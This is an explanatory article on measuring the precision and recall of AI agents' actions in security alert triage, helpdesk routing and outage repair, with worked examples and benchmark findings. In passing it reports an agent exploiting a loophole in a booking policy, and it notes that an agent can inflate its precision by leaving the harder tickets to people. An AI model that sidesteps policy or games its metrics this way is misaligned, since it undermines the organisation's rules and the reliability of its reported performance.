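# Measuring the precision and recall of an AI agent's actions before letting it act alone

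## What precision and recall measure when an agent acts

Precision and recall measure how well a system picks the right cases from a larger set. Precision is the share of its picks that were right. Recall is the share of all the right cases that it picked. If a search engine returns ten pages and eight are relevant, its precision is 80%. If the collection holds forty relevant pages, its recall is 20%.

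Precision and recall also apply to AI agents, programs that use a language model to look things up and make changes in other software. The picks are then the agent's actions, which here means decisions that change something, such as closing a security alert, assigning a support ticket or restarting a server. Organisations have begun to let agents take some of these actions without asking anyone first, and before they do so they need to know how often the agent is right. A single figure is not enough, because the same agent in the same month can be right 36% or 99.8% of the time, depending on which of its actions they count.

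### The work and who decides

Alert triage takes place in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Detection software raises alerts, mostly over harmless activity, and a first-line analyst is supposed to look at each one and either close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, a company that sells agents for this work. The survey found that teams never investigate 55% of alerts and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, but if they are even roughly right, an alert that an agent doesn't judge will often get no verdict.

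Two other jobs have a similar structure. At a helpdesk, someone reads each request and sends it to the team that can handle it. *Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, 2026) treats this first line of support as work that AI has already changed. When an online service slows down or fails, an engineer has to find the cause and choose a fix, such as restarting the service or adding capacity.

An agent can take part in any of this in three ways. It can make suggestions and leave every action to people. It can propose an action that a person then accepts or rejects (approval mode). Or it can act alone and report afterwards. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which repairs faults in cloud services, has a similar range of modes, called ReadOnly, Review and Autonomous. Microsoft's guide to these modes uses the example of a slow application server. In Review mode the agent reports high memory use, proposes a restart,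 warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode it restarts the server and then reports the restart.

However, the two buttons appear only for infrastructure operations. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without them. The same agent can therefore take some actions alone but not others, so a team does better to measure each action class (a group of actions of the same kind with similar stakes) separately.

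At present, AI in security centres usually seems to need human approval before it acts. In the survey behind Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 70% of security professionals said the AI in their centre acts with human approval, 13% said it only recommends actions, and 14% said it can act independently. Darktrace sells security software too. Kelly's article puts the share of centres that use AI for autonomous investigations at 39%. The 14% and 39% figures need not conflict, since an AI can investigate on its own and then only recommend an action. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of centres, though only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. According to Google's *AI in SRE*, the company first releases its outage agents at levels where a human approves each action, and later widens their authority along a formal scale of autonomy.

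### Four outcomes

Take a queue of 10,000 alerts a month, of which 200 are real attacks. An agent escalates 500 alerts and closes the other 9,500. Of the 500 it escalates, 180 are real attacks, which leaves 20 attacks among the alerts it closed. (In practice nobody re-examines 9,500 closed alerts, and a team would have to estimate the 20 from a sample. Suppose for now that somebody knows it.)

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
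|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Agent closes | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

With escalation as the action of interest, the 180 are true positives (TP), the 320 are false positives (FP) or false alarms, the 20 are false negatives (FN) or missed attacks, and the 9,480 are true negatives (TN). The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 500 = 36%
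- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90%
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 20 / 200 = 10%
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 320 / 9,800 = 3.3%
- base rate = (TP + FN) / all cases = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

Recall is also called the detection rate, and the miss rate, which is one minus recall, is also called the false-negative rate. People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with one minus precision, which here is 64%. Both are calculated from the 320 false alarms, but the false-alarm rate divides them by all the harmless alerts in the queue, while one minus precision divides them by all the alerts the agent escalated. An agent can therefore leave 96.7% of harmless alerts alone and still be wrong in nearly two thirds of its escalations.

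Most people start with accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, which here is (180 + 9,480) / 10,000, or 96.6%. A script that closed every alert unread would score 98%, because 9,800 of the alerts are harmless. This useless script would therefore rank above an agent that catches nine attacks in ten. Workload figures have the same flaw. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested several triage agent designs on 1,247 alerts and recorded the fraction of alerts each design sent to analysts. They pointed out that a system that dismissed every alert would reduce this fraction to zero while missing every attack.

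### Which action the figure describes

So far "positive" has meant "escalated", but it can also mean "closed", the agent's other action in this queue. Of the 9,500 alerts the agent closed, 9,480 were harmless, so the precision of "close" is 99.8%. Of the 9,800 harmless alerts, the agent closed 9,480, so the recall of "close" is 96.7%.

The agent's mistakes are the same as before, but precision errors are now recall errors and vice versa. A missed attack is a recall error for "escalate", because the agent should have escalated the alert and did not. It is a precision error for "close", because the agent closed an alert it should have left open. A false alarm is a precision error for "escalate" and a recall error for "close".

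The choice of action matters because teams usually hand over the two actions on different terms. Microsoft Defender's Security Alert Triage Agent, for example, marks alerts it judges harmless as false positives and resolves them, but leaves alerts it judges malicious open for an analyst to investigate. When such an agent escalates an alert, a person will soon find out whether it needed attention. When it closes one, the action takes effect without anyone checking. Closing is therefore the action to release, and a team that quotes a precision without naming the action might mean 36% or 99.8%, both of them true of the same agent in the same month.

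The precision of "close" should be read alongside other figures, because even closing alerts at random would give a precision of 98% in this queue (one minus the base rate). The agent's 99.8% should therefore be compared with 98%. Of the agent's closures, 0.2% are wrong, compared with 2% for random closing. This tenfold reduction in errors is easy to miss when the two results are given as precision.

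Published results show that an agent can close alerts with high precision and still dismiss a large share of the attacks. Tsegai and colleagues report closure precision under its statistical name, negative predictive value. The best of the five standard designs they studied dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts (91 of 225). It raised almost no false alarms, and its published scores imply that about 92% of its closures were correct. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a language model as a triage filter in a simulated environment and found that it removed 90% of the false positives and 31–44% of the attacks. An agent with those rates working through the 10,000 alerts would close 8,820 harmless alerts and between 62 and 88 attacks, so its closure precision would be between 99.0% and 99.3%.

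A team that plans to let the agent close alerts on its own therefore needs both the closure precision and the miss rate. Closure precision is the chance that a closed alert was harmless. The miss rate is the share of attacks that get past the agent, and it is the same whichever action the team treats as positive.

### How the base rate drives precision

Recall describes what an agent does with attacks, and the false-alarm rate describes what it does with harmless alerts. Precision mixes the two in proportions that depend on the queue. Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate:

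precision of "escalate" = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that next month's 10,000 alerts contain 20 attacks instead of 200, and that the agent behaves as before. It catches 90% of the attacks, which is 18, and raises false alarms on 3.3% of the 9,980 harmless alerts, which is about 326. Escalation precision falls from 36% to 18 / 344, or about 5%, while the precision of "close" rises from 99.8% to 99.98%. A manager who saw only the drop in escalation precision might withdraw the agent, and one who saw only the rise in "close" precision might extend its powers.

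Axelsson (1999) brought the point to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive outnumber the sick.

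Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless records, about 2% of its alarms are real. Raising that to 66% requires cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. When attacks are rare, improving escalation precision therefore requires reducing false alarms. Recall has much less effect on precision. At the lower false-alarm rate, a drop in recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision from 66% to about 58%.

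The article also calculates the probability that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds, which is close to 1 whatever the detection rate. Axelsson finds no cause for concern in this, which is reasonable if the worry is too many alarms. But it should concern anyone deciding whether an agent may close alerts, because in Axelsson's installation a detector that never caught anything would still be right 99.998% of the time when it raised no alarm.

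Base rates vary widely between queues and tend to be high in benchmarks. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an incident-response agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, of which 475, or 60%, were real incidents. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the share was 18%. Among live queues, the base rate for emails reported as phishing is about 10%, based on Microsoft's estimate that 90% are harmless, cited in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025). *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a much lower rate in the network alerts of a working security centre. A survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), summarises that result as about 0.01% of daily alerts linked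 to true attacks.

The next table shows how the agent from the running example, with 90% recall and a 3.3% false-alarm rate, would perform at each of these base rates.

| Queue | Base rate | Precision of "escalate" | Precision of "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of Begimher and colleagues | 60% | 98% | 87% |
| Benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues | 18% | 86% | 98% |
| Emails reported as phishing | 10% | 75% | 98.9% |
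| Running example | 2% | 36% | 99.8% |
| Running example with 20 attacks | 0.2% | 5% | 99.98% |
| Centre measured by Yang and colleagues | 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.999% |

Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live queue unless it is adjusted for the base rate. Begimher and colleagues report that their agent detected 97.1% of real incidents and correctly rejected 73.4% of false ones. In their test, 461 of the 546 escalations were real incidents, a precision of 84%. In the queue of 10,000 alerts with 200 attacks, the same two rates would produce about 2,800 escalations, of which 194 would be real, a precision of 7%. This estimate assumes that the rates would stay the same, but they may not, because the live queue's harmless alerts could be easier or harder to recognise than those the benchmark's makers built to look suspicious.

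### Scores that weight recall more heavily

Precision and recall pull against each other. An agent that escalates more readily will catch more attacks and raise more false alarms. To compare two agents, or two settings of one agent, people often want the pair boiled down to one number, and the usual choice is the F-score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1, which treats them alike. A larger β moves the weight towards recall. The formula is easier to interpret in counts:

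F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

In the Fβ score, each missed attack counts as much as β² false alarms. For "escalate" in the running example, F1 is 0.51. With β = 3, the 20 missed attacks count as much as 180 false alarms, and the score is 1,800 / (1,800 + 180 + 320), or 0.78. The score rises because the agent's recall is much higher than its precision.

Begimher and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing β = 3. The first is that a missed attack lets the intruder keep access, whereas a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. The second, they argue, is that when a language model wrongly dismisses an attack, it has more likely made something up or investigated too little, while a wrong escalation tends to come from caution. The first reason bears directly on the weighting, but the second is about what an error shows of the agent's abilities, and it is hard to see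 how that would justify a ratio of nine to one.

Their score of 0.942 uses the rejection rate for false incidents, 73.4%, in place of precision. They call this rate a "precision proxy", but it is usually called specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. (Their printed formula also attaches β² to the wrong term, which would give about 0.75, but the score they report fits the standard form.) The substitution makes little difference on their own cases, where true precision gives 0.956. In a queue with a 2% base rate of attacks, however, the score with true precision would drop to 0.42, while the score with the proxy would stay at 0.94, because neither specificity nor recall depends on how rare attacks are.

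The swap of labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong β. Suppose a team has decided to release "close", computes precision and recall for that action, and sets β = 3 because security teams usually favour recall. The agent scores 0.970, but the script that closes everything unread scores 0.998, with a closure precision of 98% and a closure recall of 100%. The script scores higher because β = 3 gives more weight to recall, whereas a missed attack is a precision error for "close". For that action, β has to be below one. With β = 1/3, the agent correctly ranks above the script, scoring 0.995 to the script's 0.982.

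One can also assign a cost to each type of error instead of using the F-score. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats triage as a choice between escalating and closing in which a missed attack costs far more than a false alarm. If the costs are 10 and 1, the paper's rule is to escalate whenever the probability of an attack is at least 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated. At those costs, the errors of the agent in the running example cost 20 × 10 + 320 = 520 a month, compared with 2,000 for closing everything and 9,800 for escalating everything. The agent remains the cheapest option over a wide range of costs, and escalating everything becomes cheaper only if a missed attack costs more than 474 times as much as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a missed attack is that expensive, as plenty of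 people in security might, should not let this agent close any alerts.

### Routing among many teams

Ticket routing offers more than two actions, and so does fixing outages, where the same symptom may call for a restart in one case and more capacity in another. The definitions stretch without difficulty. For each team, precision is the share of the tickets sent to it that belonged there, and recall is the share of the tickets belonging to it that reached it. Suppose a helpdesk receives 1,000 tickets and has three teams:

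| Right team | Sent to Accounts | Sent to Network | Sent to Security | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts (800) | 780 | 20 | 0 | 97.5% |
| Network (180) | 12 | 168 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Security (20) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Precision | 97.5% | 88.4% | 100% | |

The Security team would have no complaints about this agent, because every ticket the team received belonged there. But the agent also sent ten Security tickets to other queues, and only recall reflects those errors.

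There are two common ways to average over teams. A macro average takes the mean of the teams' scores, so every team counts equally. Macro recall here is (97.5 + 93.3 + 50) / 3, or 80.3%, and macro precision is 95.3%. A micro average pools the counts first, so every ticket counts equally. The agent sent 958 of the 1,000 tickets to the right place, so micro precision and micro recall are both 95.8%. These are always equal when each ticket goes to exactly one team, because a misrouted ticket is both a false positive for the team that got it and a false negative for the team that should have. The micro average is then the same as accuracy and, like accuracy, changes little when the agent does badly on a small team's tickets. If the agent had misrouted all 20 security tickets, the micro average would have fallen only one point, to 94.8%, while macro recall would have fallen to 63.6%.

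Macro averages give a team with 20 tickets the same weight as a team with 800, so a single misrouted security ticket lowers macro recall by nearly two points. Neither average reflects that a lost security ticket may do more harm than a lost password request. The per-team figures avoid both problems. They also match the decision a helpdesk has to make, since it can let an agent route account tickets alone while a person still reads the rest.

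Micro precision and micro recall can differ when the agent is allowed to leave tickets for a person. Suppose it routes 900 of the 1,000 tickets, 880 of them correctly, and leaves the other 100. Its micro precision is 880 / 900, or 97.8%, and its micro recall is 880 / 1,000, or 88%. The gap is due to the 100 tickets left for people, and an agent can raise its precision just by leaving them the harder tickets.

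## Deciding what counts as a correct action

Every figure so far depends on someone being able to say whether an action was right. In the helpdesk example each ticket had exactly one right team, but in practice two teams may both be able to handle a ticket, or the agent may find the right team an hour too late. An organisation has to decide how to score such cases before anyone labels them, since a reviewer who has already seen what the agent did can easily interpret a vague rule to match it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, offers a way to check that the rules are clear enough, which is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on the same case.

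### Steps, tickets and episodes

Suppose an agent fixes outages in episodes of ten steps each and gets 98% of its steps right. If its errors are independent, it completes about 82% of its episodes without an error (0.98¹⁰). With thirty steps per episode, the figure drops to 55%.

Errors are rarely independent, though. An agent that misreads the first log will probably get later steps wrong as well, and when errors bunch together, fewer episodes contain one. The share of ten-step episodes with no errors could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors fell in the same episode, to 98%, if all the errors fell in the same few episodes. The 82% estimate is near the bottom of that range, and the only way to find the true figure is to count the episodes that contain no errors.

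With alerts, the larger unit can flatter the agent. Suppose one attack sets off 40 alerts, and the agent escalates one of them and closes the other 39. Counted by alert, its recall is 2.5%. Counted by attack, it is 100%, because an analyst now has a lead to follow. (The running example avoids the problem by treating each of its 200 attacks as a single alert.)

Judging an agent only by how an episode ended can also mislead. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a server carries out a change but its confirmation gets lost. An agent that simply tries again may charge a customer twice and still pass a test that checks only whether the subscription was renewed, while an agent that stops safely may fail it. In the main study, which used two small open models, agents that retried after any error duplicated a change in 53% of trials, even though the same models completed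 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. Commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

The sensible unit to score is whatever the agent will do without asking. For closing alerts or routing tickets, that is one action per case. If the agent will handle an outage from start to finish, the unit has to be the whole response, with every change recorded so that a duplicate change still counts against the agent.

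### How exact a match must be

When Google tests its outage agents, it counts a fix as correct only if it matches the exact parameters of the reference answer, such as the specific binary (the program file) and version. A general suggestion to "rollback" counts as wrong. A language model grades the agent's reasoning separately, so a fix with the wrong version number is still wrong even if the reasoning is good. This strictness suits an agent that will carry out its own fixes, since nobody will be there to fill in missing details.

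Exact matching works badly when a case has several good answers. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone, using a program that compares every change an agent makes with a reference list. The program assumes that no other change would do equally well, according to its description in *ARE* (2025). Test makers can word their tasks so that this is true, but in a live outage, either moving traffic away from a failing data centre or rolling back the latest release might restore the service. If an agent acts on 100 outages, matches the reference in 70 and chooses another good fix in 15, exact matching gives it a precision of 70%, although it was right 85% of the time.

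Anthropic ran into the problem with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults in the grading, including that the program rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed these faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score was 95%. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the grading.

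The alternative is to list every acceptable action for each case and decide which details have to match. *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023), an early test of assistants that use software on a person's behalf, set such rules for each field. Email recipients could appear in any order, an optional detail that the reference left blank could take any value, and message text needed a similarity score above 0.9 against the reference. That last rule would be risky for fields that determine what the agent changes, because "restart server 12" and "restart server 21" are almost the same sentence. Froger and colleagues required an exact match for identifiers and let a language model judge only flexible fields such as free text, which seems better.

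People should write the list before they see the agent's answers. If a reviewer later finds a good answer that isn't on the list, the team can add it, but should then rescore every case of that kind, including those people handled. "Acceptable" also has to mean acceptable to the organisation. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic uses the case to show the limits of fixed tests, but an airline might think the agent deserved to fail.

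### Asking, waiting and acting too late

Most tests give the same score to an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly and an agent that asks for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 coding and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory details, and let agents question a simulated colleague. They scored the questions on precision, the share that concerned a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking. An agent that asked fifty questions, four of them relevant, and resolved four gaps out of five would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and an F1 of 14.5%.

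Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks. Given three attempts at each, it solved 91% when it had all the details and 39% when it had to work out what to ask. It resolved 61% of the missing details, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the missing details. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scoring method can also be used in live work, where "ask a person" can be treated as an action class with its own precision and recall.

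"Do nothing" also has to be a possible reference answer. Some faults clear by themselves, and restarting a server that has already recovered causes needless downtime. Anthropic advises testing both cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. For example, if a team checks only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything.

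Lateness should be defined by a limit in minutes of real time. One Gaia2 task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. On timed tasks like this, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0%, but it scored 34.4% when the testers left out the time it spent generating its answers. An agent could therefore pass a test on recorded cases that ignores thinking time and still miss its deadlines in live work.

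The following rules cover these situations:

| What happened | Precision of the action taken | Recall of the action needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked, and only a person had the answer | Right, for "ask" | Caught, for "ask" |
| The agent asked when it had enough to act | Wrong, for "ask" | Missed |
| The agent did nothing when the case needed action | No effect | Missed |
| The agent did nothing, and nothing was needed | No effect | No effect |
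| The agent took the right action after the time limit | Wrong | Missed |
| The agent acted when nothing was needed | Wrong | No effect |

The rule for late actions is the most debatable. A late escalation is usually still useful, so a team might count it as missed but not as wrong.

Farn and Shin devised a separate measure for needless and mistaken changes. They distinguished tools that change something, such as sending a message or deleting an alarm, from tools that only look things up:

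incorrect-action rate = wrong changes / all changes the agent attempted

A change is wrong if it matches nothing in the reference answers and the software carried it out without an error. Lookups don't count, because an extra lookup does little harm, whereas deleting the wrong alarm can make someone oversleep. On ToolTalk's easy tasks, only 69% of GPT-4's tool calls matched the reference, but its incorrect-action rate was 3.8%, so nearly all the extra calls were lookups or failed attempts. On the hard tasks, the incorrect-action rate was 25.1%.

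Researchers still distinguish actions that look up information from actions that change something, as they did when GPT-4 was in use. Froger and colleagues let agents make any number of lookups without penalty. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker model does lookups freely and a stronger model steps in only before a change.

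For a single action class, the incorrect-action rate is one minus precision if every attempt goes through. In the running example, the rate for closures is 20 / 9,500, or 0.2%. If escalations also count as changes, the rate is 340 / 10,000, or 3.4%, and most of it comes from the 320 false alarms rather than the 20 missed attacks. The rate also does not count omissions. An agent that never acts makes no incorrect changes, so the rate is useful only alongside recall.

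### Sound decisions and lucky ones

Suppose an agent investigates an unusual login, finds that it came from the employee's own laptop during a booked trip, and closes the alert. A week later, the company learns that a thief had the laptop. Another agent closes a similar alert without checking anything, and the login turns out to be harmless. The first agent made the better decision, even though a breach followed. When 98% of alerts in a queue are harmless, outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of decisions, because closing alerts without checking them also turns out well 98% of the time.

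People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and raises life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

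Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96.

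The participants were students and online volunteers judging medical cases, and experienced analysts reviewing alerts may do better. But the bias persisted even in people who rejected it, so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Hiding the outcome until they have given their verdict is safer.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. This applies less to an agent, whose log shows what it looked up. Baron and Hershey suggest re-examining decisions that turned out badly from the decision maker's position at the time. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) turns this into advice for case reviews.

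The standard has to be a little higher for agents, because otherwise an agent that looked at nothing would always have an excuse. A closure is sound if the agent checked what a competent analyst would have checked in the records available at the time, and if what it found justified closing the alert. Someone records the outcome later in a separate column. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tested ten combinations of models and the software around them, found that agents often failed because they investigated too little or acted too soon. Some still acted when the testers withheld the decisive evidence.

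By contrast, Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced, not the path it took, because agents often find good routes that the test's designers had not thought of. That works well for code, which a team can run and test, but a closed alert leaves little to inspect. The standard above also avoids most of the rigidity that worries Anthropic, since the agent may gather evidence in any order and with any tool.

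The two columns can give quite different results. Suppose the agent in the running example closed 300 of its 9,480 harmless alerts without the necessary checks, and 5 of the 20 attacks it missed left no trace anyone could have found. Then 9,185 of its 9,500 closures (96.7%) were sound, while 9,480 (99.8%) were of alerts that turned out to be harmless.

An organisation needs both figures. The miss rate has to be based on outcomes, as it is throughout the running example, because the 20 attacks got in whether or not anyone could have spotted them. The 300 alerts the agent closed without checking did no harm this month, but the agent would be easiest to fool on alerts like these if attackers learned which ones it closes unread.

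### Grouping actions into classes

Even with clear rules for each case, a single precision figure for all of an agent's closures can hide lower precision on a small group of dangerous cases. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 closures concern administrators' accounts, and 10 of the 20 missed attacks are among them. Overall precision is still 99.8%, but it is 98% for administrators' accounts and 99.9% for the rest.

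PagerDuty, which makes software for handling incidents, describes a more systematic way to divide the work in *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026). It analysed a few thousand code changes from the previous six months and defined ten work categories, ranging from low-risk work such as documentation, configuration changes and dependency updates to high-risk work such as new features and schema migrations (changes to a database's structure).

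Two changes in the same category can have very different stakes, so each change also gets an impact tier from one to five, based on how widely its effects spread and how hard it is to reverse. Tier five is for minor edits, such as a routine correction in a single file, while a tier-one change might affect several services or depend on a decision about the system's architecture. Size alone is a poor substitute for the tiers, since a one-line change to billing code can be riskier than a long rewrite of the documentation. The ten categories and five tiers make fifty work-and-impact groups.

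A language model assigns each change to a group, first from the ticket and the agent's plan and again from the finished code. PagerDuty compares the model's labels with those people assign. This check matters because a dangerous change in the wrong group would be judged by the record of much safer work. The company intends to use the groups to decide which changes can go ahead without review, but in July 2026 it was still only collecting evidence.

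Having fifty groups also leaves little evidence for each one. If agents wrote 1,000 changes a month, each group would get 20 on average, and the rarer ones might get none. PagerDuty lets teams apply one rule to several groups where that makes sense. A smaller team could start with a few classes, perhaps using Sah and colleagues' distinction between reversible actions, actions that a further action can make up for (such as a mistaken charge, which can be refunded) and irreversible actions.

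### A scoring sheet for one misrouted ticket

In the helpdesk example, the agent sent eight of the 20 Security tickets to Accounts. Suppose one of them arrived at 9:00 from an employee who could not log in and kept getting phone requests to approve sign-ins they had not started. The agent found that the account was locked, assigned the ticket to Accounts at 9:02 and sent the employee an acknowledgement. Accounts reset the password and passed the ticket to Security at 11:10. Security found that somebody had stolen the old password but had never got into the account.

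| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One ticket, judged by its first assignment |
| Action class | Routing, possible account theft, high impact |
| Acceptable answers, listed in advance | Security, within 10 minutes |
| Agent's action | Accounts, after 2 minutes |
| Verdict | Wrong |
| Effect on precision | One error for Accounts |
| Effect on recall | One miss for Security |
| Asking for help | Did not ask, and had no need to |
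| Delay | 2 hours 10 minutes before Security had the ticket |
| Changes | Two (assignment and acknowledgement), one of them wrong |
| Evidence available at 9:02 | The employee's message, and a sign-in log with repeated attempts from abroad |
| Evidence the agent used | The message and the account's status, but not the sign-in log |
| Soundness | Unsound, because the message alone pointed to Security |
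| Outcome, added later | Stolen password, no intrusion |

A reviewer who knew the outcome might be inclined to mark this action correct, because no harm was done, Accounts passed the ticket on, and Accounts was arguably an acceptable answer too. By the same reasoning, all eight Security tickets that went to Accounts would count as correct, and recall for Security tickets would rise from 50% to 90% without any change in what the agent did.

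## Building a set of labelled cases

An expert needs several minutes to fill in a scoring sheet like the one for the misrouted ticket, and a team needs hundreds of such verdicts to measure precision and recall. Most teams therefore take some of their reference labels, the answers against which they score the agent, from records they already hold. The main sources differ in what they cost, how soon the label arrives and how it tends to be wrong:

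| Source | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past human decisions | Very low | Minutes to hours | Repeats the mistakes and habits of the people who did the work |
| Later events, such as a reopened ticket or a confirmed attack | Low | Hours to months | Counts silence as success |
| Expert review | High | Days | Experts disagree, or lack the evidence to decide |
| Seeded cases, which have a known answer | High to build, low to score | None | Easier and tidier than real work |

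The cheap sources supply volume, and expert review of a smaller sample shows how far to trust them.

### Past decisions by analysts

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a triage system trained on analysts' decisions at Sophos, which runs a security centre for other companies. Analysts add an alert to an investigation if they take it seriously and otherwise close it as harmless. AACT, a statistical model rather than a language model, predicts which they will do, mainly from how analysts have recently treated similar alerts. The labels require no extra work, and about 90% of them arrive between 1 and 16 minutes after the alert.

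Over six months, analysts investigated 161,886 of 1,202,868 alerts. AACT was already running and had closed 728,834 of the alerts itself. Turcotte and colleagues excluded those because a model trained on its own closures would learn to repeat them. On the remaining 474,034 alerts, AACT predicted investigations with a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 78.2%. The exclusion raised the base rate of investigation from 13.5% to 34%, so the precision figure applies only to the alerts left after AACT had removed the easiest cases.

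Over six months of live use, AACT closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with an estimated miss rate of 1.36%. To estimate that rate, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, from every category. In all but two cases, the attack behind a missed alert also set off other alerts that AACT passed on to analysts. Turcotte and colleagues trace the two exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. They add that customers report most such errors and Sophos then corrects them, but customers can only report attacks they have noticed.

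Ndichu and colleagues use separate symbols for an alert's true label and the label an analyst assigned it. The running example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose analysts had caught 160 of the 200 attacks and raised no false alarms. The agent escalates 150 of those 160, along with 30 of the 40 that the analysts missed. Measured against the analysts' decisions, its precision is 150 / 500, or 30%, and its recall is 150 / 160, or 94%. The true figures are 36% and 90%. Measured precision is too low because the attacks that only the agent caught count as false alarms, and measured recall is too high because the attacks that both missed are left out.

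Microsoft has published a much broader set of analysts' decisions, called GUIDE, which Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*. It contains 1 million incidents (groups of related alerts) from 6,100 organisations over two weeks, with 1.6 million alerts and 13 million pieces of evidence. The customers' analysts graded each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive". Microsoft's triage models, trained on grades of this kind, averaged 87% precision and 86% recall across 12 regions.

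"Benign positive" has no standard definition. Freitas and Gharib treat it as informational, while *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a test of cooperating triage agents, defines it as suspicious but expected behaviour. In the region that supplied GUIDE, 81.1% of the model's errors involved confusing benign positives with another grade, and some of those errors may only reflect differences in how customers use the term.

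That explanation has limits. Freitas and Gharib say the model rarely gives a true positive another grade, and put the figure at 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test. Their results table shows that 220 of the 1,149 true positives got another grade, a miss rate of 19%. The model graded 170 of those 220 as benign positives, and how many of the 170 were dangerous misses depends on what each customer's analysts meant by the grades.

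Past decisions also provide no labels for cases that nobody decided. Microsoft drops incidents that no analyst graded, and analysts don't grade every kind of incident. Its model for choosing a response, such as isolating a device, has an average F1 of 0.99, but the test included only alerts on which an analyst had taken one of three actions. It left out the alerts on which analysts took no action, which are the majority, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would isolate a device needlessly.

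### Later events in routing

For routing, the obvious later event is reassignment. Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, studied 20 Microsoft services and found that between 4.11% and 91.58% of incident reports were reassigned at least once, depending on the service. Counting every reassignment as an error would mean that people at one service chose the wrong team for about 90% of reports.

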